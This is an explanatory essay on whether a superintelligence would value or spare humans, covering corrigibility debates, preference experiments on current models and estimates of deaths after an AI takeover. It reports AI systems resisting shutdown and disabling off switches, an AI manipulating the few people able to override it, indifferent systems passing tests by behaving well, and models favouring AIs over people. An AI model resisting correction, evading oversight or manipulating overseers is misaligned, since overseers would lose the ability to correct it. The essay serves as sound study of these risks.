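An AI that expects to finish learning may resist being switched off even while still unsure. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and records an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the off-switch paper.

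Suppose an AI thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. If it guesses which to make, its expected score is 0.5. It estimates that people left to themselves would score 0.7, so if a programmer tries to switch it off, shutting down looks better than guessing. But the AI could score 1 by refusing, finding out which of the two people prefer, and making that. If people actually want neither, the AI will still be wrong after it has learned all it can.

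Russell replied that an AI would reach such a conclusion only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. He said that if its picture of human wishes were off by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He added that an AI unsure whether further observation was harmless would ask permission for that too. Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop asking when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave it far from human values at that point.

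Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the AI would end up with the right aims, but people's advice becomes less valuable either way. In Russell's view, the AI would serve people well while seldom needing to consult them, whereas in Yudkowsky's it would stop consulting them and serve them badly. "The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide what to do.

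People whose preferences changed would have something new to tell a superintelligence. With the earlier payoffs, if a woman had a 2 per cent chance of changing her mind each year, a robot that had once been certain of her preference would gain 0.2 by asking again a year later. But it might also learn to predict those changes.

### Mistakes the AI doesn't know about

People's advice would matter most when the AI was wrong without knowing it, which is also when the AI might ignore them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an example in which a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 to half the people it might serve and −50 to the other half. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it counts the −50 as +54.

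A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever its owner tells it, because it believes that both kinds of people would benefit. This does serious harm in 5 per cent of cases, and the average loss of 2.5 outweighs anything the owner could gain in the other cases. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot can ignore it. Forcing the robot to obey the switch raises the average result to 0.9, but a faulty robot that could avoid the switch altogether would do so.

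One reply is that designers should make the robot unsure about its own code too. Carey answers that the robot would have to be unsure about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. He prefers a small shutdown module that engineers could check separately, and he thinks it could probably work alongside a robot that learns human preferences.

Other designs would make an AI accept correction without relying on people's knowledge. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a method that could apply to any goal, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks deference above the AI's ordinary task. There is some evidence that instructions can have this effect. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a test in which three leading models resisted being shut down in the middle of a task 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Instructing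 them to allow shutdown, which did not change what the experimenters knew, reduced resistance to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

Without such a design, an AI that is sure of its aims has a reason to get around human control. *The Veto Variable* (Aaron Kingsley Clark, 2026) argues that this holds even for an AI that wants people to flourish. Such an AI would have no reason to kill people, but it might manipulate the few who could override it. If 100 people held that power over a system serving eight billion, harming those 100 would barely affect total welfare.

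In all these cases, people's knowledge of their own wishes is useful because the AI already aims to satisfy those wishes. An AI that wanted only paperclips would study human preferences only to predict or manipulate people. To show that people would stay useful to that AI, someone has to identify knowledge it would want for its own purposes and explain why it would need living people to get it.

### Fresh training data

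Language models learned much of what they know from human writing, so a superintelligence might want people to keep writing. A model needs some contact with the world outside its own text, because it can't discover the depth of an unmeasured lake by generating a million essays about it and training on them.

But a robot with a weighted line could measure the lake. Telescopes, laboratories and sensors could supply other facts without people having to write them down. In mathematics, a system can attempt many proofs, use a program to throw out the ones that fail, and train on the rest. People still provide some data that machines struggle to collect. For example, some robots learn each task from hundreds of human demonstrations, but they would need fewer if they could practise by themselves.

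People would remain the best source of new facts about people, but the AI might need very few people to supply them. If eight billion people each spoke 10,000 words a day, they would produce 80 trillion words a day. One in every thousand of those people would produce 80 billion, and the AI could record those words without paying for them.

### A second opinion

A person who is much worse than an AI at finding mistakes could still catch some that it misses. If the AI overlooks 1 per cent of the flaws in its plans, and a human reviewer overlooks 60 per cent for unrelated reasons, together they would overlook only 0.6 per cent. An identical copy of the AI would overlook the same flaws, so using it as the reviewer would leave the figure at 1 per cent.

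The companion website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies replies that a superintelligence could design many kinds of AI minds, which could be more varied than people and use less energy. How well this would work depends on how much the AIs' blind spots overlapped. If a second AI missed 80 per cent of the flaws the first had missed, 0.8 per cent would get through and the human reviewer would be better, but if it missed only 10 per cent, the figure would be 0.1 per cent and the AI would be better.

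A superintelligence may find it hard to design a mind that doesn't share its blind spots if it doesn't know what they are. But it could train systems on different data, build them in different ways and compare their answers. People might be less independent than they seem, because an AI that had learned from their writing could share their misconceptions. People would also have to understand a plan well enough to criticise it. If they did prove to be good critics, a superintelligence might need only a few thousand of them.

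### Clues about aliens

Human history is the only example anyone has of how a civilisation begins. A reader suggested to Sotala that superintelligences would study it for clues about aliens, and thought this would give even an AI that wanted only gold atoms a reason to preserve people. The reader expected people to remain worth studying for billions of years, but did not claim that every superintelligence would agree.

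Others replied that one generation of living people might provide all the data the AI needed. The AI could also study other AIs, or breed new creatures and watch how their intelligence developed. It could repeat those experiments. Human history happened only once, so the AI couldn't tell from that history alone which parts were typical and which were accidents.

Much of what an AI could learn from people is about the past. Living people carry evidence of it in their genes, languages and customs, but an AI could record a great deal of that. It might then simulate history with different starting conditions. People who survived as part of an accurate simulation would face its famines and plagues.

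### Someone to start again

Vinge suggests that people could serve as a backup, which gives an AI a better reason to keep them alive. If a computer virus or an extreme solar storm disabled the machines, a written record couldn't rebuild them by itself.

People who rebuilt a superintelligence after a disaster might give it different aims. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that destroys every machine but leaves people alive. Suppose people would then have a 50 per cent chance of building another superintelligence, with a 1 per cent chance that it shared the first one's aims. Keeping people would improve the first AI's chance of eventually getting what it wants by 5 in a million. That might be worth a lot to a system with plans for a whole galaxy, but the system could probably do better by burying some shielded computers with a copy of its goals.

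A reserve population could also be small. A group of 10,000 survivors growing by 2 per cent a year would reach 40 million in about 420 years. That population is within Cotra's guess at how many people AI needs today, and a patient AI might accept the delay.

People kept as a backup would need more independence than a zoo allows, because a population that relied on machines for food would die if the machines failed. They would also need to keep the skills and materials to rebuild advanced industry. But people who could build a superintelligence after a disaster might use the same skills to build a rival before any disaster happened, so the AI would have a reason to limit the abilities that made them useful.

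### Would a curious AI keep people?

Musk has argued that an AI might spare people because they are interesting. Fortune (2023) reported his plan for "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he says such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". The blogger Scott Alexander opposes the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, where he quotes Musk's further argument that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars.

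Although Earth may well be more interesting than Mars, a curious AI could find some other arrangement of Earth's matter more interesting than eight billion people going about their lives. Even if it found people interesting, it might not treat them well, just as a collector may be fascinated by butterflies and still keep them on pins.

The reason for the AI's curiosity also matters. *Maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes between valuing truth because it helps with prediction and valuing it for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. An AI that was curious only for practical reasons would lose interest in people once it could predict them well enough. Suppose the first year of studying them is worth 1,000 units to it, each later year is worth 10 per cent less than the one before, and keeping them uses resources worth 10 units a year. After 44 years, another year of study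 would be worth less than the resources it used.

An AI that valued knowledge for its own sake might keep studying people for longer, especially if they kept doing new things. But it would value knowledge about people rather than their welfare, so it might even start a war to see what happened.

Developers would also have to produce the right kind of curiosity. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. Its example is Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" after instructions told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. Musk said that the problem lay deeper in the model and that changing the instructions had not fixed it. Grok was not a test of a truly curious superintelligence, but the failure to control what it said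 gives little reason to expect that developers could get something as subtle as curiosity right.

### A record, a sample or a simulation

Opinion polls give a rough idea of how few people an AI might need for research. A poll's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people asked, so a random sample of 1,000 gives a margin of about 3 percentage points, and a sample of a million gives about 0.1. Asking all eight billion people would remove the remaining sampling error, but few purposes would justify keeping 8,000 times as many people to do that.

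A sample would miss rare talents and anything that depends on large populations, such as the politics of a big country. An AI that wanted to study those might keep more people or simulate them. It would need some real people to check the simulation against, at least at first. If the simulated people were conscious, they might count as survivors of a kind, but the people whose lives the AI copied would gain nothing from that.

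Free people are harder to replace as a source of knowledge, because captives behave differently. An AI that wanted to know how people live when left alone would have to leave some of them alone, or make them believe it had, but it could do this with only the people on a few islands.

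## Would a superintelligence value people because they made it?

People's skills and knowledge may become worthless to a superintelligence, but people will still have made it, or at least made the machines that did. This gives it no practical reason to keep them, so it would value them for having made it only if it already cared who made it. Similarly, a man may visit his old teacher in a nursing home because he cares who taught him, even though he expects no more lessons.

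A superintelligence might care about its makers out of gratitude, kinship, respect or duty. Gratitude is a response to someone who meant to do you good, so a company that built an AI to sell subscriptions may not have earned any. Kinship doesn't depend on motives, since a son can feel tied to a father who never wanted him. Respect depends on what people are like or what they have achieved. A superintelligence might admire humans for building a mind greater than their own, but it could just as easily admire a species that had no part in making it. A duty to its makers would apply whether or not it felt anything.

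Gratitude might also exclude most people. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep AI systems going. If a superintelligence were grateful only to them, gratitude would give it no reason to spare the other eight billion. Children born after it was finished would have had no part in making it, and in little more than a century all its makers would be dead. Kinship could cover the whole species and its descendants, so it is a more useful attitude to hope for.

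### Would it owe them anything?

The closest human comparison is what grown children owe their parents. The philosopher Jane English argued in 1979 that they have no debt to repay. If a neighbour takes in your post because you asked her to, you owe her a similar favour. But children don't ask for most of the sacrifices their parents make for them, and English thought unrequested sacrifices create no debt. She thought grown children should help their parents because of the friendship between them, and that this duty ends if the friendship does.

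Because an AI can't ask to be made, its makers would, on English's view, have no claim on it for the work of building it, however much they sacrificed. They would have a claim as friends only if they and the AI had become friends, which would depend on how they had treated it.

Simon Keller argued in 2006 that debt, gratitude and friendship all fail to explain what children owe their parents. He thought parents and children can give each other "special goods" that they could get from almost nobody else, such as a parent's sense of living on through a child. In his view, children have a duty to provide these goods when their parents need them and the children are able to. The makers of a superintelligence might likewise get a satisfaction from its achievements that nobody else could. But a duty to provide that satisfaction wouldn't obviously include leaving them the land and energy they live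 on. If the system controlled all the food, it might well have a duty to feed its makers, but it would have the same duty to hungry strangers.

Philosophers have made a stronger case that people would have duties to the AIs they made than that the AIs would have duties to them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that if we created AIs with minds like ours, we would owe them more than we owe human strangers, because we would be responsible for their existence and largely for whether they were happy. A superintelligence that accepted this argument might conclude that its makers had failed in that duty. Schwitzgebel and Garza have also objected to designing such AIs to put too little value on their own lives. So if an AI had feelings, it might be wrong to build it to be endlessly devoted to its makers, even if that devotion made it safe for people.

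Even a sound argument for a duty might not affect what the system did. A system built to make paperclips could understand English's and Keller's arguments perfectly, write a good essay comparing them, and still keep making paperclips.

### Caring without owing

A superintelligence could also care about its makers without owing them anything. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold and rates his confidence in each. He has low confidence that it would favour its "bloodline". Animals care for their young because evolution favoured those that did, and he suggests that people came to care for elderly parents because the old passed on knowledge. An artificial mind has neither history, so he thinks humanity probably won't be able to claim any privilege as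 its designer.

Van Belle is highly confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of less sentient beings, and that it would protect any creature that might be able to suffer, to be on the safe side. Both principles apply to people whether or not they made the system. He is also highly confident that it would treat lesser beings as it hoped its own successors would treat it. He calls these confidence ratings subjective and says that no empirical evidence supports his list of principles.

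His reason for doubting the bloodline principle shows that an AI would probably not come to love its makers on its own, as children tend to. But adopted children love parents they aren't genetically related to, so the attachment doesn't depend on descent, and developers might be able to train an AI to have it.

Having made the system could also count against people. Van Belle imagines a superintelligence grading humanity's part in creating it. People get their best marks for the money they invested, good marks for the hardware and networks, and poor marks for the quality of the data and the purposes they gave AI systems. A superintelligence that took its origins seriously might judge careless makers more harshly than careless strangers, as a grown child may judge a careless parent.

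Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, wants developers to give AI something like a mother's care. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. She can't bear to hear it cry, and she wants it to do well. Hinton said he didn't know how to build this into a machine but thought researchers should work on it.

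Hinton's proposal puts the makers in the role of the child. The AI would care about people because developers had given it that drive, and it would care just as much if somebody else had built it. The proposal is meant to ensure that the system places a high final value on people, and it doesn't depend on gratitude.

If an AI did come to care about people, that caring might last. A mother offered a pill that would end her love for her child would refuse it, because she could see that the child would suffer. An AI that truly cared about people would have the same reason to preserve its caring when it improved itself or designed a successor. Omohundro described this resistance to changes of goal, which in this case would work in people's favour.

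But animal parents respond to cues, and cues can mislead them. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks several times their own size, partly because a cuckoo chick's call sounds like a whole nest of hungry warblers. Mothers in many species also abandon young they cannot feed. Developers who copied the parental instinct would have to make the system care about people themselves, rather than some sign of people, and keep caring when this conflicts with its other aims.

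### What training on human writing might pass on

AI systems might acquire some human concern for others without anyone designing it. Language models learn by predicting human writing, which is full of people looking after one another. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this training, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, might leave AIs with a slight regard for humanity. It compares this to how people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want the octopuses to die out if saving them took few resources and was completely safe. How much such a weak regard would help humanity depends on how many resources it would take to support people.

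A reader objects that AIs trained on human data might also treat people the way humans have treated indigenous peoples and the species they drove to extinction. Another reader answers that people spend some resources on endangered animals and on historic things that are no longer useful. Both are right about how people have behaved, so the fact that an AI learned from humans is only mildly reassuring.

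Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb values along with knowledge, and that they need those values to pick out what is relevant from an impossibly large number of options. If so, Bostrom's thesis that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal would not apply to them. Heylighen also thinks these models have no drives of their own, because they produce text for people and take their goals from the user's prompt.

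A system without goals of its own would remove the danger, but it wouldn't value anyone for their own sake either. This description also fits a chatbot better than an agent that works for days with little supervision. In the shutdown tests that Thorstad describes, some models resisted being switched off even though nobody had asked them to keep themselves running. A model that predicts human writing also has to imitate murderers as well as nurses, and learning what kindness is from both doesn't necessarily make it kind.

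In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that concern for people is a very narrow target. Training rewards behaviour, and many different preferences can produce the same behaviour during training. They imagine a chatbot called Mink, which a company trains to delight its users. Once Mink had the power, it might choose artificial conversation partners that expressed delight more readily than people do.

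Suppose a contented user sends 20 delighted messages a day. An AI that cares about people and an AI that cares about delighted messages would both try to please that user, so no test of how they treat users would tell them apart. Then both become able to write a small program that produces a million delighted messages a day. The AI that cares about people would have no interest in the program, but the other would use it and no longer need people.

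Training an AI to be kind to people may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, because human writing contains so many examples of what people consider kind. A good language model can already explain why replacing your friends with a message generator would not be kind to them. But understanding kindness doesn't mean that training has made the model aim to be kind, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to check whether it has.

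### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares support their reply with the example of natural selection, which produced human minds by favouring genes that left more copies of themselves. If creatures tended to serve whatever had made them, people would try to have as many descendants as possible rather than use contraception.

Heylighen explains how this kind of gap arises, although he uses the theory to argue that language models are safe. Evolution gave animals internal signals that stand in for survival, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill the animal. Sweetness guided people's ancestors to ripe fruit. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people now buy calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy the taste but do nothing for survival.

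The comparison with natural selection is weak evidence about gratitude. Natural selection has no feelings and never meant anyone well, so people can't be ungrateful to it, whereas human makers can speak, suffer and ask for help. The comparison is better evidence about training, because it shows that a process can produce wants that match its target only under the conditions in which those wants formed.

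Even then, the example supports both sides. Natural selection also produced parents' love for their children, and that love has survived contraception. Parents who choose to have only one child usually love it, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. This love is very good for the children even though it does nothing to spread the parents' genes.

The outcome for people depends on how the AI comes to value them during training. If it became attached to people themselves, as parents are to their children, they might be safe even after it had stopped following its developers' instructions. If it valued people only as a source of something else it wanted, such as approval, it could replace them with another source, much as people can get sweetness from a sweetener instead of fruit.

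Unlike natural selection, developers can choose the examples a system learns from, look for bad results and correct the next version. But natural selection had an enormous number of attempts, and developers may get only one with a system too powerful to correct. The comparison shows that training can go wrong in this way, but not how likely that is.

### How models weigh people against AIs

Experiments on present models can at least show whether they have picked up any tendency to favour people or other AIs. None of the experiments below were designed to test whether a model favours the people who made it, so they are evidence about concern for people in general rather than gratitude.

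The best-known results come from Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, many thousands of times, and fitted a score to each outcome that best explained the choices. To compare different amounts of different things, they fitted a curve of the form

value = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants for each kind of thing. They measured well-being in quality-adjusted life years, each worth one year in full health. They found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some people. It would also trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. If someone asked it outright, the same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

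These exchange rates are less precise than they sound, because a modest change in the fitted scores can halve them. If a is 1 for both people and AIs and b is 2.3 higher for AIs, the model's exchange rate is 10 years of a person's well-being for one year of an AI's. If b is only 1.6 higher, the rate is about 5 human years for one AI year.

The wording of the question can also create a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the questions about nationality with GPT-4o. When the model had to favour one side, it again ranked countries. When it could choose a neutral answer, it consistently valued all the lives equally. The test didn't include AIs, so it doesn't show whether a neutral answer would also remove GPT-4o's apparent selfishness.

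In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment with five newer models and 50 outcomes. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed. For instance, saving a life ranked above receiving money in every setting. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings, and for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest.

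Rankings about human life and the AI's own survival were among the least stable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other three settings. It would be hard to tell from these rankings how much the model values people, because they change with what the model is writing.

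*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) put 12 older models in the place of an android, using dilemmas based on the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. In one, the model can sacrifice another android to save a person. In another, the sacrifice would save information that could save a person. In a third, the model has to shoot an android to get information that would help protect people. The researchers then ran the shooting dilemma again with the game's pictures and dialogue. The table gives the percentage of trials in which four of the models put human interests first.

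| Model | Save a person | Save the information | Shoot to get information | Shoot, in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 98 | 84 | 87 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 94 | 61 | 1 | 0 |

All 12 models saved the person at least 94 per cent of the time. Seven usually refused to shoot, and in the game only two ever did. Li and colleagues see this as giving up on putting people first. Another explanation is that the models object to doing the killing themselves, as many people would, especially when the benefit is only information. The first dilemma, in which they almost always saved the person, is the cleaner test of how they rank a person against a machine.

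### Do AIs prefer their own kind?

If AI systems felt any kinship, they might feel it for one another rather than for people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *AI–AI bias*. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models describe the same items. The models then chose which item to recommend from each pair of descriptions, seeing the pair in both orders. When GPT-4 had written the machine version, the models chose it 89 per cent of the time for products, 78 per cent for papers and 70 per cent for films. Human judges chose it 36, 61 and 58 per cent of the time.

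The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, and for films described by the weaker GPT-3.5 there was no real gap between people and models. Still, the difference for products is too large for better writing alone to explain, unless the human judges were very poor at recognising it.

A model can prefer machine prose without being loyal to machines, though. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the same choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. The main finding held, but models favoured their own text by an average of only 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The data would almost certainly have revealed an advantage of 5 points. Żatuchin, who declares that he runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, concludes that the models share a taste for one style. A person who used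 a chatbot to write an advertisement would benefit from that taste as much as an AI would. But people who wrote their own might gradually lose business to those who didn't, even though no AI wished them harm.

More recent models seem to show some regard for other AIs as such. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) placed five models in seven work settings. In one, a model managed a second AI whose code was attracting abusive comments. In another, it had to design an experiment that might distress the AI it was testing. Nobody mentioned the second AI's welfare, but some models comforted or protected it. When an experiment put an AI in an impossible situation, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the AI a way to leave 29 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2 per cent.

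Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also more considerate towards models from their own family, but Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards other Groks. Cassel and colleagues don't know why. A model may have more reason to trust one that thinks as it does, and they stress that seemingly caring behaviour may have another motive.

Two of their findings could matter for people if they carried over to more powerful systems. Opus 4.8 showed more regard for another AI when helping it meant giving up less, and when the other AI was larger. People would be small minds by a superintelligence's standards. And if earlier AI systems did most of the work of designing a superintelligence, any preference it had for its makers might be for those systems, with people as more distant ancestors.

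### Would a stronger system act on what present models say?

A model's stated preferences may have no effect on what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings were coherent enough to predict 94 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

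Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The writing models could have done better, since entries won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt urged effort. The outcome did affect their work when winning would pay for something plainly harmful. Those entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached.

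So a model that ranks its own well-being above an American's, or says it cherishes humanity, may never act that way.

Other studies find a closer link. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they liked with how they behaved in a virtual environment and which topics they chose to discuss. Stated preferences reliably correlated with behaviour, though more in some models than others. Slama and colleagues, whose 2026 work Zhou and Ackerman summarise, found that preferences predicted which donations models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' stated preferences to predict their choices in the last round of various games. The predictions were most consistently wrong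 about how much money the models would take for themselves. Stated preferences therefore seem to predict choices and advice better than performance, and they may be least reliable when the model itself stands to gain.

It isn't clear whether this will improve as models become more capable. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences and acted on them more often. In open-ended questions, the largest models gave the answer they valued most over 60 per cent of the time. If that trend continued, a superintelligence's preferences would predict its behaviour well. But Trhlik and colleagues found that, of their five models, the smallest was the least affected by context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most. The two results are compatible, because a more capable model could be more coherent within each setting and also better at noticing which setting it is in.

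A superintelligence would also be able to do without people, which no present model has been able to do. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big*, argues that you can't infer that someone doesn't want a thing if they have never had the chance to take it. A friend may show no wish to rule the universe, for example, but they have never had the opportunity. Present models have always needed people, so treating people well has never required them to give up much.

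Suppose you think a system is equally likely to care about people or to be indifferent to them. In a test, a caring system would treat people well 99 per cent of the time, and an indifferent one that still needed them would do so 90 per cent of the time, because that would serve its own interests. If the system passes, the chance that it cares rises only from 50 to about 52 per cent. Repeating the test would help little if the indifferent system understood its position, since it would have the same reason to behave well every time.

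## If people were useless to it, what would it take to spare them?

Nobody can yet tell how much a superintelligence would care about people, but it might spare them even if it cared very little. By the earlier test, a system with no use for people spares them only if its concern for them, plus anything third parties would give it to spare them, outweighs what it would give up by doing so. For a system with galaxies to use, that could be a minute share of its resources.

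### Sunlight and time

A superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might build a Dyson sphere, a set of solar collectors surrounding the Sun. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky calculates how much energy it would lose by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. Earth catches only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the superintelligence would lose that share of its energy.

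People's bodies need far less. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts the total at 800 gigawatts for eight billion people, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though growing their food takes much more. Keeping Earth habitable would also take some engineering. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so it would be hard to keep a gap lined up with Earth to let sunlight through, and heat from the collectors could overheat the planet unless the system aimed it elsewhere.

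To spare people, an AI would probably give up more by delaying its spread into space than by leaving them sunlight. The universe's expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wanted to settle as many as possible would lose some by starting late. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one in five billion of those an AI could still get to. The table extends this to other delays, assuming 100 billion stars in each galaxy.

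| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 25 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 300 billion |
| 3 years | 1 in 1.7 billion | 900 billion |

Earth's daylight, by comparison, is less than a billionth of the output of one star.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also thinks the main drawback of sparing people is delay. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could build factories at full speed, pause to move everyone into shelters, and then carry on, even if its industry boiled the oceans. Keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI longer, because more of the early industry would have to go into space. In the discussion under the piece,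 he puts that delay at less than three years and probably less than one.

The option that takes the fewest resources might be to keep people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains that run as software. Greenblatt guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources and that uploads might take about a trillionth. But he later told readers that scanning everyone's brain would cause a delay comparable to the delay for shelters.

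Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, gave a similar range in a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year.

Soares argues that people are also a danger, since a species that has built one superintelligence could build another. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them forever. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to less than one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That is plausible for an AI that already controls everything, but one that had only just taken over would be less able to guard against people and in more danger from them.

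### Would it pay even a tiny cost?

Yudkowsky objects that nobody buys a thing they don't want just because it is cheap. If the French billionaire Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, then about $77 is the same fraction of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's total output, but he won't send $77 to whoever asks. If he gave $77 each to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

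Christiano agrees that an AI would have no reason to spare people if it had no interest in them and nothing to gain from outsiders, but he thinks complete indifference is unlikely. He argues that human societies would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on preserving the environment, on strangers they mostly don't care about, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He sees many ways an AI could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that made it, and he knows of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would rule this out with confidence. He adds that an AI could also have a slight preference for harming people.

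An AI that cared slightly about people would still have to weigh that concern against everything else it wants. One of Greenblatt's readers compares this to buying fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends all their money on peaches, rather than putting 1 per cent of it towards apples.

An AI that set aside a billionth of whatever it owned for people's benefit would accept a month's delay to spare them, because the delay would use only a sixtieth of that share. An AI that valued people's survival as highly as a million stars would not, because it would lose 25 billion stars by waiting a month.

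Greenblatt is thinking of the AI with the budget. He points out that even people who want to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics reply that people can say this because they have no real sense of how much a galaxy contains, whereas a superintelligence would have one. One critic thinks that such insensitivity to scale would badly damage an AI's other abilities. Greenblatt answers that an AI might care about more than the final arrangement of matter, and might, for example, object to killing creatures that already exist. Neither side has much evidence, and the tiny percentages are reassuring only if the AI would judge what it gives up as a share of the total.

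### Haste, rivalry and neglect

Even an AI willing to set aside resources for people might let them die if it was in a hurry. If it valued next year's results at 0.9 of this year's, a month's delay would lose it nearly 1 per cent of everything it hoped to achieve, instead of one part in 60 billion. Thompson expected a superintelligence to be very patient. In the earlier comparison, that patience gave it more reason to replace its human workers, but here it means the AI would lose little by waiting while everyone reaches a shelter. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people instead.

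Competition between AIs could have the same effect as impatience. If two equally large AIs were each doubling in size every month, and one stopped growing for a month to build shelters, it would end up half as big as its rival. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

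An AI might also never get around to sparing people. People and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities, because the effort outweighs the benefit. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at acting on such priorities, but he doesn't rule out neglect.

### How many people would a takeover kill?

Greenblatt combines these considerations to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative.

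He considers three ways people could die. The AIs might kill them to win or keep power. The AIs' industry might make Earth unlivable as a side effect. Or the AIs might want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it would amount to killing them.

To estimate the risk of deaths from industry, he starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody would reward them for it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because of haste, rivalry or neglect. The chance that the AIs have a motive and it is sufficient is then 68 per cent (0.85 × 0.8). He also gives a 30 per cent chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This reduces the 20 per cent to about 15 and raises the chance of a sufficient motive to 72 per cent.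 That leaves a 28 per cent chance that industry would kill a large share of people, which he lowers to 25 because the AIs might not want to expand quickly.

| How people die | Chance that everyone dies | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry | 15% | 30% of people die on average |
| The AIs want people dead or altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
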